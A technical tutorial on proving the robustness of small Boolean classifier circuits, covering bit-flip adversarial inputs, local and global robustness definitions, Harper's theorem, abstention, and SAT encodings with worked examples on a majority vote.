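# Exhaustive formal verification of small Boolean classifiers with SAT solvers

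## What is a small Boolean classifier?

A Boolean classifier is a circuit of logic gates that reads a fixed number of bits and returns a class. Small ones, with at most a few hundred gates, suit devices on which a neural network would take too much chip area or power. In *Tiny Classifier Circuits*, Iordanou, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search to find circuits of no more than 300 gates that classify the rows of a data table. The intended uses include cheap flexible chips for food packaging. Other researchers train layers of gates much as they would a neural network.

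Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only a sample. Chip designers rely on programs that prove an optimized circuit gives the same outputs as the original for every input. A Boolean classifier is also a circuit, so the same programs can work on it directly. The property to be proved is usually robustness, which means that a small change to an input doesn't change its class.

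### Functions, gates and circuits

A Boolean function takes n bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. A gate computes a simple Boolean function. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. An inverter outputs the opposite of its single input. A circuit consists of gates wired together without loops, so one pass from the inputs to the outputs determines the value of every gate. A circuit used as a classifier needs only one output bit to distinguish two classes, and has several output bits when there are more classes.

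A majority vote over three bits makes a convenient running example. Call the bits a, b and c, and let the class be 1 when at least two of them are 1. Four gates compute it:

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

The truth table, which lists the output for every input, has eight rows. The last column gives the smallest number of bits an attacker must flip to change the class.

| a | b | c | Class | Flips needed |
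|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The five-bit version returns 1 when at least three bits are 1, and its truth table has 32 rows.

A function is different from a circuit, because many circuits can compute the same function. The majority vote could also be computed with three AND gates, one for each pair of bits, and two OR gates to join them. An artificial neuron can compute a majority vote too. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three binary inputs, which outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. There are only eight possible inputs to check. If C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when A or B is 1; if C is 1, it outputs 1 only when both are.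 This is the majority vote over A, B and the opposite of C. Because the inputs and output are bits, the decimal weights matter only through the truth table they produce.

### From raw values to bits

Most interesting records do not arrive as bits, so a feature encoder turns their raw values, such as an age or a category, into the bits that the classifier reads. The choice of encoder affects what any later proof is about.

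The thermometer code is a common way to encode numbers. It has one bit per threshold, which is 1 when the value has passed that threshold. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025), a paper on whether people can change models' predictions about them, encodes the age of an account with thresholds at 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days. An account 400 days old becomes 1100. Since the ones always fill from the left, only five of the sixteen four-bit strings can occur: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111.

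Categories usually get a one-hot code, with one bit per category and exactly one bit set to 1. *IMLI* (2020), a paper on learning classification rules, gives the example of encoding red, green and yellow as 100, 010 and 001.

A record with both an account age and a colour label takes seven bits. For example, a red account 400 days old is 1100100. There are 128 strings of seven bits, but only 5 × 3 = 15 of them encode a record. The others are ill-formed, such as those describing an account older than 730 days but younger than 365, or one that is both red and green.

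The effect of a single bit flip therefore depends on which bit changes. Only two of the seven strings one flip away from 1100100 are well-formed, and both move the account age into a neighbouring bracket. Changing the label from red to green takes two flips, because one bit must be turned off and another turned on. The number of flips between two codes also does not reflect how far apart the raw values are. Accounts aged 366 and 729 days have identical codes, while accounts aged 729 and 731 days differ in one bit.

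### Adversarial inputs and robustness

An adversarial input differs from another input by a small permitted change, but the classifier assigns the two inputs different classes. For bit strings, the natural measure of change is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. The flip budget k is the most bits the attacker may change.

The permitted changes must be chosen separately. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) distinguish a setting in which every point of the input space counts from one in which explicit constraints rule some points out, and note that automated reasoning tools generally assume the unconstrained setting. On encoded data, such a tool may raise a false alarm by reporting that 1100110 receives a different class from 1100100, although no account is both red and green. Ignoring the constraints cannot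 produce a false guarantee, because a proof that covers every string within the flip budget also covers the well-formed ones.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, avoid such false alarms by including well-formedness in the solver's formula. They also measure the change differently, allowing each numerical feature to differ by a fixed number of bits while the categorical features stay the same. Constraints can also be directional. *Responsiveness Verification* lets an account's age increase but never decrease, so 1000 can become 1100 but not the reverse.

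An input v is locally robust if no permitted change within the flip budget k alters its class. Formally, f(x) = f(v) for every permitted x with d(x, v) ≤ k, where f is the classifier and d is the Hamming distance. In the three-bit vote, 111 is locally robust for k = 1 because any single flip leaves two ones. The input 110 is not, because flipping either of its ones leaves a majority of zeros. Only 000 and 111 are locally robust for k = 1. In the five-bit vote, the 12 of 32 inputs with zero, one, four or five ones are locally robust for k = 1, and only 00000 and 11111 are for k = 2.

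Global robustness applies to all permitted inputs instead of one fixed input. Any two permitted inputs within the flip budget of each other must receive the same class. The majority vote fails this requirement because 110 and 100 differ in one bit but belong to different classes. If all bit strings are permitted, any classifier that uses both classes fails in the same way.

Papers define these terms differently. Shi and colleagues define the robustness of an input as the distance to the nearest input of the other class, which is the last column of the truth table above. They call an input "k-robust" when that distance equals k, so a 2-robust input is locally robust for a flip budget of 1. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) extends the measure to features with more than two values. It counts changed features instead of changed bits, so going from red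 to green counts as one change.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a claim, such as "110 is locally robust for k = 1". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows it to answer true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every claim.

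Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a plain search for adversarial inputs can be complete under their definition, which requires only that the verifier confirm every true claim. If the search answers "true" whenever it finds nothing, it will confirm every true claim, because there is no adversarial input to find. But it will also answer "true" when it misses an adversarial input that exists, so that answer does not guarantee that the claim is true.

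Many verifiers for neural networks are sound but incomplete. According to *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, this is usually because they compute bounds that are certain to enclose the network's true values but can be loose. If the bounds satisfy the claim, so does the network. If they are too loose, the verifier returns "don't know", even though the claim may be true. Exact solvers instead search for an adversarial input and return SAT if one exists or UNSAT if none does. The names come from satisfiability, since a SAT solver finds an assignment of bits that makes a Boolean formula true or shows that there is none.

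### What it costs to try every input

The simplest sound and complete verifier runs the classifier on every input and checks the results, without using a solver. Ordinary processors do this faster than one might expect, because a single instruction applies the same logic operation to every bit of a machine word. A program can pack a different input into each bit position and compute a gate's output for 32 or 64 inputs at a time, as *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains.

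The three-bit vote shows the trick on a small scale. Write the columns of its truth table as three eight-bit words:

- a = 00001111
- b = 00110011
- c = 01010101

Applying the four gates to whole words evaluates the classifier on all eight inputs in four operations. The result is 00010111, which is the class column of the table read from top to bottom.

A circuit of 300 gates that reads n bits needs 300 × 2ⁿ / 64 word operations in total. We assume one processor core does one billion of these a second, which is a modest rate.

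| Input bits | Number of inputs | Time for 300 gates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 5 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 hours |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 61 days |
| 64 | 18 quintillion | 2,700 years |

The assumed rate is about right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, timed a form of exhaustive simulation on parts of an industrial arithmetic circuit, to prove that two internal signals always carry equal values. A part with 1,097 gates and 30 inputs took 13 seconds, where the formula predicts 18. One with 2,262 gates and 32 inputs took 132 seconds, where the formula predicts 152. No part with 36 or more inputs finished within the one-hour limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory, because the method stores one bit per signal for every possible input combination, which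 at 36 inputs comes to 8 gibibytes per signal. A program that evaluates 64 combinations at a time, checks them and discards them needs almost no memory, so time is its only limit.

A program can evaluate a small classifier with fewer than roughly 40 input bits on every input without a solver. Checking claims about pairs of inputs takes somewhat more computation but is still feasible. The truth table of a 40-bit classifier fits into 128 gibibytes, and a program can use it to check whether any of the 22 trillion pairs of inputs that differ in one bit fall into different classes.

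Many realistic classifiers fall below the line. Iordanou and colleagues calculate the number of input bits by multiplying the number of features by the bits per feature, which they set to two or four. Even at four bits per feature, 16 of their 33 datasets have 40 input bits or fewer, while one with 1,637 features has 6,548. These totals are upper limits on the number of bits a circuit reads. Most of the evolved circuits read only some of the available bits, and a circuit of 300 two-input gates with a single output can read at most 301. Enumeration can ignore the bits a circuit does not read.

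More hardware only slightly increases the number of input bits that can be checked exhaustively. Each extra bit doubles the work, so using a thousand processor cores adds about ten bits. With that many cores, checking every 50-bit input takes an hour and a half, but checking every 64-bit input still takes almost three years.

Local robustness is a partial exception, because the claim covers only inputs close to a given one. With 64 input bits and a flip budget of 3, there are 43,745 strings to try, which takes no noticeable time. With a budget of 8, there are 5.1 billion, which takes about 24 seconds. The 2,700-year estimate applies to claims about every input. Above roughly 40 bits, proving those claims requires reasoning about the circuit itself.

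The difficulty of that reasoning depends on more than the number of inputs. Chen and colleagues ran a SAT solver on the same signal pairs. It settled all 16 pairs with 36 or more inputs in under a hundredth of a second each, including one with 96 inputs and 4,280 gates. On ten pairs with only 28 to 32 inputs, it ran for an hour without an answer, while exhaustive simulation took at most a little over two minutes for each. Those ten pairs contain dense chains of XOR gates, which Chen and colleagues identify as the main cause of the solver's poor performance.

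## Which robustness claims can hold for every input?

If every n-bit string is a permitted input, the only globally robust classifiers are those that give every string the same class. If a classifier gives two strings u and v different classes, we can turn u into v by flipping the bits where they differ, one at a time. At least one of these flips must change the class. The strings before and after that flip differ in one bit and have different classes, so global robustness fails for a flip budget of 1 and for every larger budget.

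In the five-bit majority vote, flipping one bit at a time leads from 00000 through 10000, 11000, 11100 and 11110 to 11111, and the class changes between 11000 and 11100. Any classifier that assigns two or more classes across its inputs must have a pair like this, differing in one bit but classified differently, regardless of how its circuit works.

Binary search can find a step where the class changes. It first evaluates the string halfway along the walk. If that string's class differs from u's, the first half contains a change; otherwise the second half does. Repeating this on the half that contains a change narrows a walk of 784 steps to one step in ten evaluations.

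Izza and Marques-Silva prove the corresponding result for real-valued features and extend it to discrete ones. They also tested it on 13 binarized neural networks (whose weights and activations take two values) trained on small images. They used a solver on two copies of each network to search for two images that differ in one pixel value but receive different classes. The solver found such a pair for every network, in 0.24 to 158 seconds. Since the walk guarantees that a pair exists, the experiment tests the solver's speed, not the networks' robustness. Starting from two images of different classes, the halving method would have needed at most twelve evaluations per network.

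### Are local and certified robustness impossible too?

Izza and Marques-Silva draw wider conclusions from this result. One example is a classifier that reads a single number and returns class 1 if the number is about 0.6946 or more. Its five training values are 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and all keep their class under any change smaller than 0.0054. Izza and Marques-Silva still consider it an error to call the classifier robust, because an arbitrarily small change can alter the class of a value at the threshold. They conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is in fact not robust. They direct this criticism at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, which tests local robustness on inputs sampled from existing datasets.

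A local robustness claim is about one named input, so it can hold even if the classifier is not robust at every input. In the five-bit majority vote, 11111 keeps its class under any two flips, even though changing 11000 to 11100 changes the class. Likewise, a proof that a network is robust at one image remains valid if the network is not robust at others. But proving robustness at a hundred sampled images does not show that the whole network is robust.

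Izza and Marques-Silva's case against certified robustness depends on how they read its definition. They quote a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set around x". They formalize this with one distance for all inputs, which the walk rules out, but the quoted wording lets the distance vary with the input. In the five-bit vote, a certificate could correctly guarantee that the prediction stays the same under any two flips for 11111, any one flip for 11110 and none for 11100.

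### How many inputs lie near the other class?

The walk proves only that one vulnerable pair exists, but there are usually many more. In the five-bit vote, every input with two or three ones is one flip from the other class, and these make up 20 of the 32 inputs. No classifier that splits the inputs evenly can have fewer such inputs. This follows from a theorem in Harper's *Optimal numberings and isoperimetric problems on graphs* (1966).

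A Hamming ball contains every string within some fixed distance of a central string. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) states the theorem that a Hamming ball has the smallest boundary of all sets of its size, where the boundary is the set of strings outside the set but one bit flip away from it.

If a classifier puts half of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits in each class, at least 12,870 inputs, or 39%, are one bit flip from the other class. The proof uses the boundary of a set, meaning the strings outside it that are one flip from a string inside. The 16,384 strings with at most seven ones form a Hamming ball, and its boundary is the 6,435 strings with eight ones. By Harper's theorem, no set of 16,384 strings has a smaller boundary. So at least 6,435 strings in class 1 are one flip from class 0, and the same argument with the classes swapped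 gives at least 6,435 more in class 0.

The 15-bit majority vote has exactly 12,870 inputs where flipping one bit changes the output. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018) notes that exact Hamming balls are the only sets of their size with the smallest possible vertex boundary, which is the set of outside points one bit flip away. Therefore, among classifiers that assign half of all inputs to each class, only majority votes, possibly with some input bits inverted, match this count.

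Harper's theorem also gives the minimum for larger flip budgets. The table shows the smallest possible share of inputs within k flips of the other class, for any classifier that splits the strings evenly.

| Input bits | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 39.3% | 69.8% | 88.2% |
| 41 | 24.5% | 46.7% | 65.1% |
| 101 | 15.8% | 30.9% | 44.9% |

Which robustness claims can hold for every input depends on how many bits the circuit reads. If a balanced circuit reads 15 of 6,548 available bits, the 15-bit row applies. A circuit that copies one input bit to its output is the worst case, since flipping that bit always changes the class.

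A detector for a rare class can be locally robust at almost every input. For example, an AND of 15 bits returns 1 only for the string of all ones, so only that string and its 15 neighbours are one flip from the other class.

A change of class can be correct. If the majority vote is the correct rule, then turning 11000 into 11100 changes the correct answer too. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three definitions of a successful attack: the new input's predicted class must differ from the original's predicted class, the original's true class, or the new input's own true class. They prefer the last because it counts only real errors.

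Under their version, robustness is still severely limited, because Harper's theorem also applies to the set of misclassified strings. If a classifier of n-bit strings is wrong on 1% of them and n is large, about 1.17√n flips are enough to turn half of all strings into misclassified ones, and about 2.34√n are enough for 99%. For 1,000 bits, that is 37 and 74 flips.

These results assume that all strings are equally likely. Diochnos and colleagues caution that the results do not cover the distributions behind images, voices or other practical data. Encoded records are also far from uniformly distributed, but a count over the whole space weights ill-formed strings the same as well-formed ones.

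### Local robustness on a list of inputs

Plain global robustness is unattainable, so researchers prove weaker claims, some of which they also call global robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of the term.

The simplest option is to prove local robustness separately for each input on a finite list. If the list is a random sample, the share of robust inputs on it estimates the share among future inputs from the same source. This estimate has sampling error, even though the proof for each listed input is exact. Izza and Marques-Silva object that nobody would need a classifier if the inputs were known in advance, but that applies only if the list is supposed to contain every future input.

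The records a classifier must label correctly also limit which flip budgets are achievable. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two locally robust inputs of different classes must be more than twice the permitted distance apart. For bit strings with a budget of k flips, the two inputs must therefore differ in at least 2k + 1 bits. If they were closer, some string would be within k flips of both and would need to have both classes. So if two records with different correct classes differ in only four bits, no classifier can be both correct and locally robust at both records for k = 2. A developer can check for such pairs before training.

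### Robustness above a confidence threshold

Many classifiers also produce a confidence score, which tends to be low where the class changes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses this score to define a weaker form of global robustness. If an input's confidence exceeds a threshold, every permitted input close to it must have the same class. The walk does not refute this weaker claim, because the class can change at a step where both inputs have low confidence.

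Kresse and colleagues adapt the definition to networks of logic gates. Their circuits output a block of bits for each class and predict the class whose block has the most ones. The confidence is that block's share of all the ones. The five-bit vote fits this scheme if each 1 in the input counts for class 1 and each 0 for class 0. A three-to-two vote then has confidence 0.6, a four-to-one vote 0.8 and a unanimous vote 1.

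*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 definition is too strict. In its example, a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, but as a cat with 60% confidence after a few pixels change. The 2024 definition forbids this, even though the wrong answer does no damage if the user rejects every answer below 80% confidence. The paper's "symmetric" definition therefore compares two inputs only when the network's confidence on both exceeds the threshold, whereas the older, "asymmetric" definition requires this of only one.

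The five-bit vote shows how the definitions differ. The last two columns give the largest flip budget for which each claim holds.

| Confidence above | Inputs covered | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Two flips can turn 11110 into 11000. With the threshold at 0.6, this violates the asymmetric claim, because 11110 has confidence 0.8 and the class changes. It does not violate the symmetric claim, because 11000 has confidence 0.6, which does not exceed the threshold.

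A higher confidence threshold allows a larger flip budget but covers fewer inputs. If no input exceeds the threshold, the claim is vacuously true. Kresse and colleagues look for the lowest threshold at which the claim holds, using binary search with a SAT solver call at each step. They then confirm that some input reaches that threshold.

A classifier can satisfy both definitions and still give wrong answers with high confidence scores across a whole region of inputs.

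### Restricting the permitted changes

The walk also fails if any string along it is not permitted. The permitted inputs form a graph, with an edge between two inputs whenever the attacker may turn one into the other. A classifier is globally robust exactly when all connected inputs have the same class. A globally robust classifier can therefore use two classes only if the graph has at least two disconnected parts.

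A globally robust classifier must give two well-formed records the same class if the flip budget allows one to be changed into the other, so records linked by a chain of such changes form a group that shares one class. With a budget of 1, the 15 well-formed records with an age bracket and a colour form three groups, one per colour, because changing the colour takes two flips. Of the 32,768 ways to divide these records between two classes, only eight are globally robust, and in all eight the class depends only on the colour. With a budget of 2, red can become green, so the groups merge and only the two constant classifiers are globally robust.

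The protection at a budget of 1 comes from the one-hot code. If the encoder stored red, green and yellow as 00, 01 and 10, one flip could turn red into green. Forbidding the attacker to change the colour is more dependable, because it works for any code and any budget. Letting the age increase but never decrease does not help, because if two neighbouring brackets have different classes, the attacker can start in the lower one and move up.

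Athavale and colleagues criticize earlier methods that group the inputs by their categorical features and compare only inputs within the same group, because under such a definition numerical features alone cannot change a robust classifier's output. For the account records, this would make age irrelevant. Kresse and colleagues also keep the categories fixed but add a confidence threshold, so that numerical features can still affect the output.

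If a robustness proof covers only some inputs, those must include every input an attacker can make the classifier process. For example, a proof about well-formed records does not protect against someone who can write arbitrary bits directly to the classifier's input, unless the device rejects ill-formed strings.

### Allowing the classifier to abstain

Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier decline to classify an input. Their definition of global robustness requires that two inputs within the permitted distance never receive different classes, but it allows the classifier to abstain on either.

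Any classifier can be made globally robust if it is allowed to abstain. It answers only when a check shows that the input is locally robust, meaning that every input within k flips gets the same class. Two answered inputs with different classes must then be at least 2k + 1 flips apart, so a local check for k gives a global guarantee for 2k. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on classifiers built from decision trees, describes a similar construction, which answers only inside a region where the original classifier is provably stable.

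For the five-bit vote and k = 1, the check fails on every input with two or three ones. The classifier answers the other 12 of the 32 inputs:

- It returns 0 for 00000 and the five strings with a single one.
- It returns 1 for 11111 and the five strings with four ones.

Going from at most one 1 to at least four takes at least three flips, so an attacker with two flips cannot turn one answer into the other. A single flip can still cause an abstention, for example by turning 11110 into 11100. Something else, such as a person or a slower system, must then handle the case. Replacing each abstention with a default class would remove the guarantee, because the classifier would then answer every input and some single flip would change one answer into the other.

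A guarantee that only has to cover one flip needs fewer abstentions. The vote can return 0 for up to two ones, abstain on exactly three, and return 1 for four or five. It then answers 22 inputs, and inputs with opposite answers are at least two flips apart.

Leino and colleagues point out that a classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so a guarantee means little unless we know what share of inputs receive an answer. They train their neural networks to answer correctly and robustly on the training data, so that the networks ideally abstain on inputs unlike real data. They report that 63% of test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, received a correct answer certified as robust to changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance.

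The local check takes little computation for a small flip budget, and a confidence threshold can take even less. In the five-bit vote, abstaining whenever the confidence is 0.6 or lower leaves the same 12 answers and requires only a count of the ones. In other circuits, flipping one bit of a high-confidence input can produce a confident answer of the other class. A verifier must rule out every such pair of inputs before a device can rely on the threshold.

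## How does a SAT solver cover every input?

A SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies a formula, rather than running the classifier on one input after another. The formula describes the circuit, the permitted changes and the requirement that the class differ, so any satisfying assignment contains an adversarial input. If the solver proves that no satisfying assignment exists, no permitted change alters the class, even though the solver may have examined very few inputs individually.

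### From gates to clauses

Most SAT solvers accept only formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with OR, and a CNF formula joins clauses with AND. An assignment satisfies the formula when it makes at least one literal true in every clause. Below, ¬ means NOT and ∨ means OR.

The Tseitin encoding turns a circuit into clauses by giving each gate its own variable. The three-bit majority vote, (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)), has four gates and so needs four new variables. Clauses force each variable to equal the output of its gate. For the gate p = a AND b, three conditions are enough: if p is 1, then a is 1; if p is 1, then b is 1; and if a and b are both 1, then p is 1. "If p then a" is equivalent to the clause ¬p ∨ a, because both fail only when p is 1 and a is 0. Each of the other gates also needs three clauses, for a total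 of twelve.

| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = a AND b | (1) ¬p ∨ a, (2) ¬p ∨ b, (3) p ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b |
| q = a OR b | (4) q ∨ ¬a, (5) q ∨ ¬b, (6) ¬q ∨ a ∨ b |
| r = c AND q | (7) ¬r ∨ c, (8) ¬r ∨ q, (9) r ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬q |
| y = p OR r | (10) y ∨ ¬p, (11) y ∨ ¬r, (12) ¬y ∨ p ∨ r |

For each of the eight inputs, the values the circuit computes for p, q, r and y are the only ones that satisfy all twelve clauses. The input 110, for example, forces p = 1, q = 1, r = 0 and y = 1.

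An AND or OR gate takes three clauses and an XOR gate takes four. Inverters take none, because a clause can use the negation of any variable. A circuit of 300 two-input gates therefore becomes at most 1,200 clauses. The gate variables keep the formula small. Stating that the XOR of 20 bits is 1 takes 524,288 clauses without them but 77 with them, four for each of the 19 XOR gates in a chain and one for the output.

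### Two queries solved by hand

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) builds a robustness query from a limit on how much the input may change, an encoding of the network, and the condition that the predicted label differs from the correct one. The same scheme works for any circuit if the correct label is replaced with the class the circuit assigns to the original input.

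One example is the input 111, which has class 1, with a flip budget of 1. Clause 13 requires the other class. Clauses 14 to 16 enforce the budget by requiring at least one bit in every pair to stay 1.

- (13) ¬y
- (14) a ∨ b
- (15) a ∨ c
- (16) b ∨ c

The solver relies mainly on unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Clause 13 sets y to 0, so clause 10 forces p = 0 and clause 11 forces r = 0. No other clause forces a value yet, so the solver has to try a value for an unassigned variable.

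Suppose the solver tries a = 1. Clause 3 forces b = 0, because a AND b must be 0. Clause 4 forces q = 1, and clause 9 then forces c = 0. But clause 16 requires b or c to be 1, so this is a conflict.

With a = 0, clauses 14 and 15 force b = 1 and c = 1. Clause 5 forces q = 1. Clause 9 now fails, because c and q are both 1 while r is 0. Both values of a lead to a conflict, so the answer is UNSAT and 111 is locally robust for k = 1.

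For the input 110, the class is again 1 and clause 13 stays the same. A flip now means a = 0, b = 0 or c = 1, so the budget clauses change to a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬c and b ∨ ¬c. The solver again derives p = 0 and r = 0 and tries a = 1. Clause 3 forces b = 0, the last budget clause forces c = 0, and clause 4 forces q = 1. Every clause now holds, so the solver returns 100, an adversarial input one flip from 110. If it had tried a = 0 first, it would have found 010 instead.

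More clauses can encode other restrictions on the attacker, such as requiring one-hot codes to stay well-formed. If the classifier has several output bits, one clause can require at least one of them to change.

### Learning from conflicts

Trying both values of every bit would be no better than enumeration. Modern solvers avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Biere (2023) names GRASP (1997) and Chaff (2001) as the seminal CDCL solvers. A CDCL solver repeatedly assigns a value to a variable and propagates the consequences until it reaches a satisfying assignment or a conflict. After a conflict, it identifies the values that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and jumps back to an earlier point in the search.

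To analyze the conflict under a = 1, the solver starts with clause 16, b ∨ c, which failed because b and c were both 0. Clause 9, r ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬q, had forced c to 0. Clause 16 contains c and clause 9 contains ¬c. No value of c makes both true, so at least one of the clauses' other literals must be true. This step, called resolution, gives the new clause b ∨ r ∨ ¬q. Resolving with clause 4 replaces ¬q with ¬a, and resolving with clause 3 replaces b with p ∨ ¬a. The result is ¬a ∨ p ∨ r. Since p and r were already 0 before the guess, the solver learns ¬a.

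This clause excludes all four inputs with a = 1, although the search had reached only the input 100. A learned clause that contains w of n input bits excludes 2ⁿ⁻ʷ inputs. With 64 input bits, a clause that contains three of them excludes an eighth of all inputs, or about 2.3 quintillion. Learned clauses can also contain gate variables, and they then exclude every input that gives those gates the forbidden values.

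Jumping back matters most in larger formulas. Suppose the formula also contained two unrelated variables, d and e, and the solver had chosen values for them before trying a = 1. A solver that only backtracks would find the same two conflicts for each of the four combinations of d and e, for a total of eight. With 20 unrelated variables, it would find more than two million. The learned clause ¬a contains none of these variables, so a CDCL solver returns to the point before its first guess and sets a to 0. The second conflict then arises without any guess, which proves UNSAT.

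Researchers have also proved that learning can give an exponential advantage. In a paper in *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026), Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh describe a CDCL solver that solves a family of formulas about orderings in polynomial time. Any solver of the older backtracking type, DPLL, needs exponential time on the same family.

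### Encoding the flip budget

The hand-solved queries enforce the flip budget with one clause for each forbidden pair of flips. In general, a budget of k flips needs a clause for every set of k + 1 bits, which soon becomes impractical as k grows. Compact encodings use extra variables to count the flips instead.

A sequential counter keeps a running total. Let fᵢ be 1 if bit i has flipped, and let s(i, j) be 1 if at least j of the first i bits have flipped. Then

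s(i, j) = s(i − 1, j) OR (fᵢ AND s(i − 1, j − 1)).

In words, there are at least j flips among the first i bits if there were already j before bit i, or if there were j − 1 and bit i has flipped too. For five bits of which the second and fourth have flipped, the counter looks like this:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At least one flip so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
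| At least two flips so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A budget of 1 requires the last row to stay at 0, so this combination exceeds the budget at the fourth bit. Narodytska and colleagues encode the formula in both directions because they also use it to compute neuron outputs. An upper limit needs only the clauses that raise the count, about half of the total.

A sorting network instead uses comparators, each of which replaces two bits with their OR and their AND, to move the ones towards one end. Output j of the network is 1 exactly when at least j bits have flipped, so the encoding enforces a budget of k flips by setting output k + 1 to 0. With three bits and k = 1, that output is itself a majority vote over the flips.

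The table compares clause counts for 64 input bits. The sorting network is Batcher's odd-even design, which has 543 comparators at this size, and each comparator takes three clauses.

| Flip budget | Forbidden sets | Sequential counter | Sorting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,016 | 188 | 1,630 |
| 3 | 635,376 | 438 | 1,630 |
| 8 | 27.5 billion | 1,063 | 1,630 |
| 16 | 1.4 quadrillion | 2,063 | 1,630 |

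The counter grows in proportion to the budget, while the full sorting network stays the same size. At 64 bits, the counter is smaller for budgets up to 12. In both encodings, once k bits have flipped, unit propagation fixes all the others at their original values, so the solver never guesses changes that exceed the budget.

*Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives smaller encodings. They use roughly 4n clauses for n bits when the budget is small compared with n, and roughly 2n when it is small compared with the cube root of n. The smallest earlier encodings needed about 7n for budgets of six or more. These figures leave out lower-order terms, which can matter at 64 bits, and fewer clauses do not always make the search faster.

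A solver can also count the flips in its own code instead of using such clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe solvers that handle the neurons of binarized networks this way. But the standard formats for proof certificates do not support these counting constraints, so certifying the answers takes extra work.

### Finding the fewest flips

A single query checks whether k flips are enough to change the class, and repeating it with different values of k finds the smallest k that works. For the input 111, the query is UNSAT for k = 1, so one flip is not enough. It is SAT for k = 2, where the solver might return 100. The smallest number of flips is therefore 2, as in the truth table.

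With binary search, a 64-bit classifier needs at most seven queries per input. A counter or sorting network provides a variable for "at least j flips", and changing the budget only changes which of these variables must be 0, so the solver does not have to start over for each query. Let t be the variable for "at least two flips". The clause learned at 111 becomes ¬a ∨ t, meaning that if a keeps its value of 1, changing the class takes at least two flips. This clause holds for every budget, so the solver can reuse it in later queries.

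MaxSAT solvers automate the search. They satisfy all the mandatory clauses and as many of the optional ones as possible. If each bit has an optional clause that is true when the bit keeps its original value, the best solution is an adversarial input with the fewest flips.

### Two copies for claims about pairs

A claim about all pairs of inputs has no fixed starting point, unlike a local query, which starts from a known input. The formula therefore contains the circuit twice, once with inputs a, b, c and output y, and once with inputs a′, b′, c′ and output y′. XOR gates compare each input bit with its counterpart, the budget limits how many of these gates output 1, and two clauses set y to 1 and y′ to 0. The opposite case, with y at 0 and y′ at 1, needs no separate query because swapping the copies turns it into this one.

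For the three-bit vote and k = 1, the formula has 41 clauses:

- 24 for the two copies of the circuit
- 12 for the three XOR gates
- 3 for the budget
- 2 for the outputs

When all strings are permitted, a pair such as 110 and 100 must exist, and the solver finds one. The two-copy query becomes useful when it includes the restrictions that make a global claim possible. In the five-bit vote, for example, requiring both inputs to have a confidence above 0.6 makes the query UNSAT for k = 2 and SAT for k = 3, which confirms the budget given earlier for the symmetric claim. If the restrictions differ between the two inputs, as in the asymmetric confidence claim, swapping the copies no longer gives the same query, so the solver must check both cases.

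With 64 input bits and a budget of 3, a local query covers 43,745 strings around one starting point. The two-copy query covers that many for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible starting points, or about 8 × 10²³ ordered pairs.

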